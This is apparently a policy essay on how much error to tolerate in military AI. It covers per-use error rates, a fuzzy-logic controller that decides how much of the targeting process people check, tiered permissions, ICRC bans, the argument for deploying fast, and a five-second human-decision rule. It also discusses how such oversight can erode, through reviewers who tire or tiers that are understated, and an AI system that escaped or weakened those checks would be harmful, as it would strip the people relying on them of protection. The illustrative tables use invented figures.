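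### One model for every function

A general-purpose model's error rate varies by task, so a contract cannot set a single rate for it. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark in which language models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, though newer models may do much better. By contrast, the Air Force observed no hallucinations when its planning tools worked from a fixed briefing package.

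Different tolerances can still apply if officials approve each use separately. The table shows invented error rates for two versions of one model.

| Use | Highest tolerable rate | Old version | New version | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft supply requests | 5% | 4% | 2% | Switch to the new version |
| Check plans for fuel and timing | 2% | 3% | 1% | Begin using the new version |
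| Summarise intelligence for target reviewers | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | Keep the old version |

The new version's average error rate is about half the old one's, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes in target review, where they could do the most harm. An armed force that looked only at the average would adopt the new version for every use. Keeping the old version for target reviewers is technically simple if the software is modular, and the January strategy requires designs whose components the military can replace. But the strategy also rules out working with models that are "months or years old", so an officer who kept the old version might need an exception.

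Separate approvals require a lot of testing. In May 2026 the Pentagon began allowing advanced models from eight companies on its most highly classified networks, up from one. If each company released a new version every three months, and testers checked every version separately for logistics, planning and targeting, they would run 96 sets of tests a year. If each set took 30 days, about eight would be under way at any time. The Pentagon could reduce the load by using fewer models for targeting, or by rerunning only the tests most likely to reveal a change.

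If the same model summarises an intelligence report, drafts the plan and then checks the target list, it may repeat a misreading at each step and so fail to catch it in the final check. A force could use a different company's model for that check.

Limits on what individual users do may be the hardest to enforce. Through GenAI.mil, the Department of War aims to give its three million personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level. An officer short of time could paste a target file into an assistant tested only for office work, and it would probably return a fluent summary. Training and written rules would discourage this. The department could also set the assistant to block such files, or log each attempt to track how often people relied on the model for tasks it hadn't been tested on.

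## What are the arguments for and against tiers set by consequence?

A tiered threshold requires more accuracy, testing or human review as the consequences of error become more serious. Britain's risk ratings and the Pentagon's hazard standard already work partly this way. Some proposals apply the idea to single targets, levels of command, everyday tasks and whole classes of weapon.

### Matching oversight to a commander's risk tolerance

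In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College designed a controller that sets how much of the targeting process people must check. It is intended for a large war in which AI could find thousands of possible targets faster than analysts could re-inspect them. For each target, the controller uses the classifier's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a dial.

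The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. In the designers' example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". Nine rules, one for each pair of categories, set the level of human involvement. For example, involvement is at its maximum when confidence and tolerance are both low, and at its minimum when both are high.

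Four rules apply in this example, each with a weight of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The controller scores minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1, then takes the average. If the four rules call for minimum, moderate, moderate and maximum involvement, the average is 0.5. This is between the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, so the target gets moderate oversight.

With maximum oversight, a person verifies the output of every step. With moderate oversight, the software proceeds to the next step by itself unless its confidence or its assessment of the risk of unintended harm fails a strict test. With minimum oversight, the software does everything up to the final authorisation, which a person always gives.

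The design saves analysts' time for doubtful cases, but it treats the classifier's score as a probability, so an overconfident model would receive too little oversight. The dial also reflects how much risk the commander will accept, which may differ from how much harm a mistake would do. Lowrance and colleagues expect commanders to choose a low setting near civilians and a higher one in open country or when the enemy is about to overrun their troops. But the setting will probably stay the same for some time, so a target beside a school could get the same oversight as one in an empty field. Lowrance and colleagues suggest that the controller could also take account of likely collateral damage, which would largely fix this problem.

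They also suggest that the controller could learn how much oversight to require based on whether people had to correct its past decisions. This is riskier, because if tired reviewers stopped making corrections, the controller would learn to require even less review.

### Permissions by type of employment

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) would vary what AI agents may do in the Brazilian armed forces by type of work.

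| Type of employment | What the agent can see | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive logistics, financial and maintenance data | Search and combine data with the most freedom, but only to produce reports and analyses |
| Strategic | Consolidated intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios, while generals and the defence ministry decide |
| Operational | Command and control data for a theatre of war | Propose courses of action for the commander to approve |
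| Tactical | Sensor data from one platform or unit, possibly in real time | Give alerts and suggestions, while a person directly controls any effect on weapons |

The scheme limits what the software can do, barring any agent from carrying out an attack by itself, but it does not limit how often the software may be wrong. Permissions are easier to enforce than error rates because an agent with no connection to a weapon cannot fire it, however badly it performs, though it can still mislead the person who does.

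Braga and colleagues propose testing a prototype in a simulated exercise by comparing its recommendations with experts' plans and measuring how often people override it, but they set no passing score. They also warn that language-model agents become less reliable over long sequences of actions, so an agent that handles single requests well may still fail at planning an operation.

### A matrix from civilian project work

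Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for civilian teams that work with AI, rates each task on four questions. How well defined is the task? How easily can somebody verify the output? How bad would an error be? How well has the AI already performed at this specific task? A matrix turns the answers into one of four tiers or rules AI out:

- Tier 1: a person does the work with help from AI.
- Tier 2: AI produces the output, and a person reviews all of it before use.
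- Tier 3: AI produces the output, and people check a sample afterwards, at first 20 percent.
- Tier 4: AI works alone within set limits, and people audit it periodically.

In Bara's framework, a tool needs at least three successful work cycles to reach Tier 2, five more to reach Tier 3 and eight more to reach Tier 4. A critical error moves it down at once, and any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. A model's reputation for general ability doesn't affect its tier. An armed force would have to count trials instead of cycles, since one cycle could include five outputs or 5,000. Bara describes the thresholds as estimates and has not yet tested the framework in the field.

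The table applies the matrix to three military decisions, with invented ratings.

| Decision | Well defined? | Easy to verify? | Harm from an error | Proven ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder boots for a base | High | High | Low | Mature | Tier 4: the software places orders within a budget |
| Plan a brigade's move, far from the enemy | Medium | Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 1: staff write the plan with the software's help |
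| Nominate a building as a target | Medium | Medium | High | Emerging | No AI |

With a longer record of good performance, the planning tool would rise to Tier 2 and the target-nomination tool to Tier 1. Because nobody may use the nomination tool until then, its record would have to come from exercises, or from running it alongside analysts without influencing real strikes. No task with high potential harm can rise above Tier 2, so a person would always review every nomination.

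The matrix works badly for a ship under missile attack. The task is well defined, but nobody can verify the output in the few seconds available, and a mistaken shot could destroy an airliner. On a plain reading, low verifiability and high potential harm rule out AI, which would leave the crew without automatic defences. This is because the matrix includes the harm from a wrong output but not the harm from doing without the software. A military version would have to include both, as the formula for setting a decision threshold does.

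### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would also ban those that target people. The first ban would probably cover many autonomous weapons that use machine learning.

The treaty would allow every other autonomous weapon to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and not a house that has become a target because a sniper is inside. It would also limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it attacks, and would allow its use only where no civilians are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible. Where that was not feasible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

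The ICRC models its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people partly on the law of landmines. States first restricted mines, and in 1997 most of them banned mines that a person sets off, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. The ban on autonomous weapons would apply however low their error rate was. Software that proposes people as targets for an officer to approve would fall outside both of the ICRC's proposed prohibitions, because they do not cover decision support.

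### The case for tiers

Tiers let testers focus limited trials where they can prevent the most harm. Suppose testers can run 3,000 trials a year on three tools: one that orders boots, one that checks plans for fuel and timing, and one that nominates targets. If each tool gets 1,000 trials and makes no errors, testers can show that each has an error rate below about 0.3 percent. That is more assurance than anyone needs for boots, and perhaps too little for targets. If they instead run 60 trials on the boot-ordering tool, 240 on the plan checker and 2,700 on the targeting tool, again with no errors, they can show error rates below about 5, 1.25 and 0.11 percent.

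Tiers also let low-risk tools into service sooner. The Pentagon now addresses slow approval with a board that waives rules. Courtney, who recommends a tiered pathway for certifying AI, points out that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. Under a tiered rule, the boot-ordering tool would automatically qualify for a short test, and officials would have less reason to waive the longer test for every tool.

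A third benefit is that accountable people can decide before a crisis how to balance one kind of error against another. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro gives the example of soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives. Firing at every suspicious white van will kill civilians, but waiting for certainty may let a bomb reach the soldiers. Santoro argues that leaders should decide beforehand how much of each risk to accept, because a frightened soldier with seconds to act can't do so consistently.

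Santoro also argues that the highest tier should not always rely on a last-minute human check. In a fast engagement, the person is under stress and may know no more than the software. Operators could do more good by watching for signs that the whole system has started to go wrong, such as a sudden change in what it attacks. This argument is persuasive for missile defence but much less so for an attack on a fixed building, where a reviewer has time to look at a new photograph. Tiers therefore need to account for how much time and independent evidence a reviewer has, as well as how much harm is possible.

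### When function is a poor guide

Setting tiers by military function, with loose rules for logistics, stricter ones for command and the strictest for targeting, would be simplest but can misjudge the risk of individual tools. In Bara's matrix, a forecast of cracks in helicopter rotors might have a well-defined task, medium verifiability, an established record and high potential harm, which puts it in Tier 1. Software that looks for reasons to remove buildings from a target list might have medium ratings for definition and verifiability, an emerging record and low potential harm, since a false alarm takes an analyst half an hour to check. It would fall in Tier 2 and get more freedom than the logistics tool.

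The type of system isn't a reliable guide either. Wood and colleagues argue that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter much more. The same image classifier could help a unit avoid traffic or choose what to bomb.

Defenders of tiers by function can reply that officials can usually agree quickly on whether a tool is used for targeting, while they may argue for months about how much harm it could do. Targeting errors are also probably more serious, on average, than supply errors. Function is therefore a good starting point. For example, a military could place every targeting tool in the top tier until somebody shows that it belongs lower.

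Tiers based on function alone fail, which favours tiers based on consequence. A rule that allowed more error in all logistics software would cover rotor forecasts, casualty evacuation and ammunition for troops in contact with the enemy. The Brazilian proposal comes close to this mistake because it gives agents the most freedom with maintenance data. The agents may only write reports, but a mistaken report that a rotor is sound can kill a crew if it leads mechanics to skip an inspection.

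### When an output finds a new use

An output may move from a low tier to a high one when people put it to a new use. Suppose software labels lorries in drone images so that planners can estimate how busy a road is. If it gets 10 percent of the labels wrong, the estimate hardly changes. A year later, a targeting staff searches the same labels for enemy supply columns. The software and data are the same, but one label in ten could now lead to an attack on a farmer's lorry.

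Tiers by function have an advantage here because the labels have clearly moved from logistics to targeting, and a simple rule could require new tests at that boundary. But the rule would not cover a change of use within logistics, such as when a planner starts using the traffic estimate to decide which road is free of mines.

A better solution is to attach the tier to each decision rather than to the software or its data. Anyone who wanted to use the lorry labels for a strike would then have to show that the labels were accurate enough for that purpose, or find independent evidence. This would work only if the labels came with a record of what testers had checked. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes something similar, a mandatory "model card" for each military AI system that lists its known failures and the uses it has not been certified for.

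The record is easy to lose when software merges many sources. A single symbol on a commander's map might combine a radar track, an old photograph and a traffic label, each tested to a different standard. The system could mark the symbol with the weakest standard among the sources it depends on. This may be too cautious when one strong source is enough, but it would stop a poorly tested label from seeming more credible because it appears beside better evidence. Militaries can still rate each use of a tool by its consequences, but this problem rules out giving the tool one permanent rating.

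### When nobody knows the consequences

Officials have to assign a tier before they know what errors a system will make or whom those errors will harm. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues adapt a method from climate policy to this problem. They consider the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, how vulnerable those are, and what safeguards exist. The same weapon can therefore pose a greater risk beside a hospital whose patients cannot leave than in a desert.

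They then combine the severity and likelihood of harm in a matrix with four ratings: negligible, low, high and extreme. They also adjust for the strength of the evidence. Evaluators may treat a low probability of mistaken targeting based on weak evidence like a somewhat higher probability based on strong evidence. This is a sensible rule for new AI systems because it gives programmes a reason to collect better data.

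The example matrix also shows how crude tiers can be. It puts all probabilities up to 20 percent in one band, so a major harm with a 15 percent chance gets the same "low" rating as one with a one-in-a-million chance. At 21 percent, the rating jumps to "high". Blanchard and colleagues offer these bands as a first sketch and mention fuzzy categories and continuous scales as possible improvements. An armed force would need much narrower bands at the bottom of the scale, like those in the Pentagon's hazard standard.

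Two evaluators can reasonably give the same weapon different ratings, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that developers may then see the scheme as arbitrary. They also consider a formula from legal theory. It multiplies a weapon's interference with a principle, such as protecting civilians, by the importance of that principle, then divides the result by the same product for the military interest that the weapon serves. A higher result calls for less tolerance. They decline to put numbers into it, partly because there is no consensus on the risks and any figures could look arbitrary.

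A single standard for all uses would not remove this uncertainty. Someone who demands 99 percent accuracy everywhere is still making a judgement about consequences, because they are treating boots and air strikes the same way. Uncertainty is a better reason to have only a few broad tiers, and to place a tool in the higher one when evaluators disagree, than to have a single standard. Planning tools would often start in the higher tier, since the harm from a bad plan depends on many later decisions. This caution means that some useful tools will face unnecessary tests.

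### Why a programme might understate its tier

People who run a programme usually want to deploy it, and a high tier means more tests, more reviewers and more delay, so they have an incentive to seek a low one. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy strengthens this incentive. It requires the Pentagon's AI office to rank a wide set of projects by speed and impact and report on them monthly. It also calls for measures of deployment speed and bases future funding mainly on separate measures of use and mission impact. A serious error might reduce a project's measured impact, but none of these measures directly counts errors.

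Programme managers could lower a tool's tier without lying by describing target nomination as "situational awareness", dividing one risky tool into three that look harmless separately, or counting a reviewer as a safeguard without measuring how many errors the reviewer catches. Tiers set by function have the same weakness, because somebody has to decide whether a tool that ranks suspicious buildings belongs to intelligence or targeting.

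The remedy is to have the tiers assigned by people who don't benefit from a low rating. An independent office could do this, publish its criteria where secrecy allows and audit a sample of tools each year. If 38 of the Pentagon's 378 uses of AI were in too low a tier, an audit of 30 chosen at random would find about three of them. That would reveal a problem but leave about 35 wrongly rated tools in use, so auditors should concentrate on the ratings where a mistake would matter most.

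Bara concedes that some teams will ignore the rules under pressure, and that no framework will work where leaders routinely put speed ahead of quality. This limits tiers, as it does any safety rule that people can evade. Who assigns the tier therefore matters as much as the number of tiers.

### The cost of waiting

In his January strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth makes the best-known argument for speed, that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The Department of War describes military AI as a race, tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and expects to collect feedback from users within days and update systems faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, soldiers fight with worse tools while better ones are being tested.

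The argument is sometimes right, as an invented example shows. A city faces 100 missiles a month, its defences stop 90, and each missile that gets through kills three people on average. New software should stop 95, which would save 15 lives a month. There is a 10 percent chance that the software has a hidden fault and will stop only 60, in which case 90 more people would die each month than do now. One month of testing would find the fault.

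If the city skips the test, it has a 90 percent chance of saving 15 lives during that month, an expected gain of 13.5. It also has a 10 percent chance of losing 90 lives for every month that the fault goes unnoticed, an expected loss of nine lives a month. Immediate deployment is therefore better than testing first only if operators would notice the fault in less than a month and a half.

Operators would probably notice such a fault quickly, because missiles would start hitting the city. A faulty target-nomination tool could go unnoticed for years if nobody investigated the strikes. Learning from use works when people can find mistakes soon and undo them, so it suits a supply forecast. Speed is therefore a good argument for light rules in some tiers, but not in all of them.

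The strategy does not draw this distinction. It sorts its seven main projects into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise, which covers office work, but all seven must report progress monthly and hold a first demonstration for users within six months. An agent that helps with paperwork faces the same deadlines as one that supports kill-chain execution.

Hegseth's claim that delay does more harm than error is itself about consequences, so officials can test it for each use by estimating both harms. The speed argument therefore defeats only schemes that count the harm from acting and ignore the harm from waiting. Under a scheme that counts both, urgent defensive software could receive a short test and a quick review even though its mistakes can kill.

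### Would "better than people" be enough?

A simpler rule, with no tiers, would allow any AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. It would also stop critics from demanding perfection only from software. In response to the common worry that war is too unpredictable for a trained model, Santoro argues that an exhausted person with seconds to decide may do no better in a situation too new for the model to handle.

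This standard would be too strict for some uses. A clerk might make mistakes in 1 percent of boot orders, and software in 3 percent. If the software frees ten clerks for other work, and each mistake only makes a soldier wait a week for boots, an army could sensibly choose the software.

It would also be too lax for others. As with mine detection, software that did slightly better than people could still cause intolerable harm, especially if it made many more decisions.

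Comparing software with people works better as one requirement within the tiers than as a replacement for them. In the top tiers, a force could require software to match experienced staff on every dangerous kind of error and also meet a stricter limit. In the bottom tiers, it could skip the comparison and ask only whether the tool is worth its cost.

### If machines should never choose whom to kill

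Some people object to machines selecting human targets at any error rate. In an October 2023 joint appeal, the United Nations and the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that should not be crossed, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Such a weapon attacks anyone who matches a profile, perhaps a body's shape and heat, so nobody has considered the particular person and decided they should die. Many critics see this as an insult to human dignity. They also worry that responsibility is spread so thinly among programmers, buyers and commanders that nobody bears it.

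The strongest reply is that a ban could increase civilian deaths. If an autonomous weapon killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, five more people would die under a ban, and they might well have cared more about surviving than about who or what made the decision. Older weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. For example, artillery crews often never see the people they hit.

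Supporters of a ban can point out that the crew at least chose to attack a particular place at a particular time, and that most states have banned the mine, which explodes whenever someone steps on it. They can also doubt that the weapon would save lives, since there is no public evidence from war that autonomous weapons tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. But such evidence wouldn't end the disagreement, which is about whether saving lives is all that matters.

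Santoro partly answers the worry about responsibility. Military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and the same distinctions could apply to an engineer who hid a known fault or an official who bought a weapon without proper checks. That would make it easier to hold someone to account, but it would not answer the objection about dignity.

If the moral objection is right, tiers set by consequence cannot settle every case, because no level of accuracy would make these weapons permissible. But the objection does not apply to parts forecasts, fuel checks or defences against missiles, so a tiered scheme can accommodate it by adding a prohibited category, as the ICRC proposes.

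The moral line is hard to apply when software picks a person and an officer approves the strike after a glance. The officer has formally chosen whom to kill but may have barely considered that person. A ban limited to autonomous weapons would not cover this practice, so people who care about the moral line also have reason to care about how reviewers work.

### A minimum that no accuracy can remove

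Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, however accurate the weapon is. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. The group also wants proof that an AI system is robust and explainable before the Pentagon awards a contract.

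A legal minimum is harder to weaken than tiers alone, because officials can revise a rating and a commander under pressure can accept more risk, but neither can repeal a law. It would also require anyone who wanted to remove the person from a decision to justify doing so.

But five seconds is very little time. The group cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. Part of this research tested drivers of automated cars, who can see the road in front of them. An officer judging whether a building is still a barracks would need far longer. The group accepts that time is only a first condition, and that operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for each recommendation.

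Its account of the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 shows why more time alone may not help if the person taking a step does not understand what it does. After the loss of the British Tornado, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before firing. An officer then ordered them to "ready", intending only to prepare, and the system automatically fired on an American aircraft. The officer had either never known or had forgotten that this would happen.

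A minimum based on what the reviewer can check would be more useful, though harder to write into law. For a fixed site, it could require recent evidence from a source other than the software. For a weapon that people supervise in action, it could require tests showing that operators can recognise a bad engagement and stop it in time.

The five-second rule also varies with consequence. Its exemption for urgent defence treats a ship under attack differently from a strike on land because delay has different consequences for each. The proposal therefore supports tiers by consequence more than it opposes them, and adds a minimum requirement for the strictest tier. The group acknowledges that the strongest operational case for autonomy is a weapon whose radio link the enemy has jammed. Nobody could use the five seconds then, so the commander would need a waiver before launch, while it is still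 possible to decide how far the weapon may travel and what it may attack.
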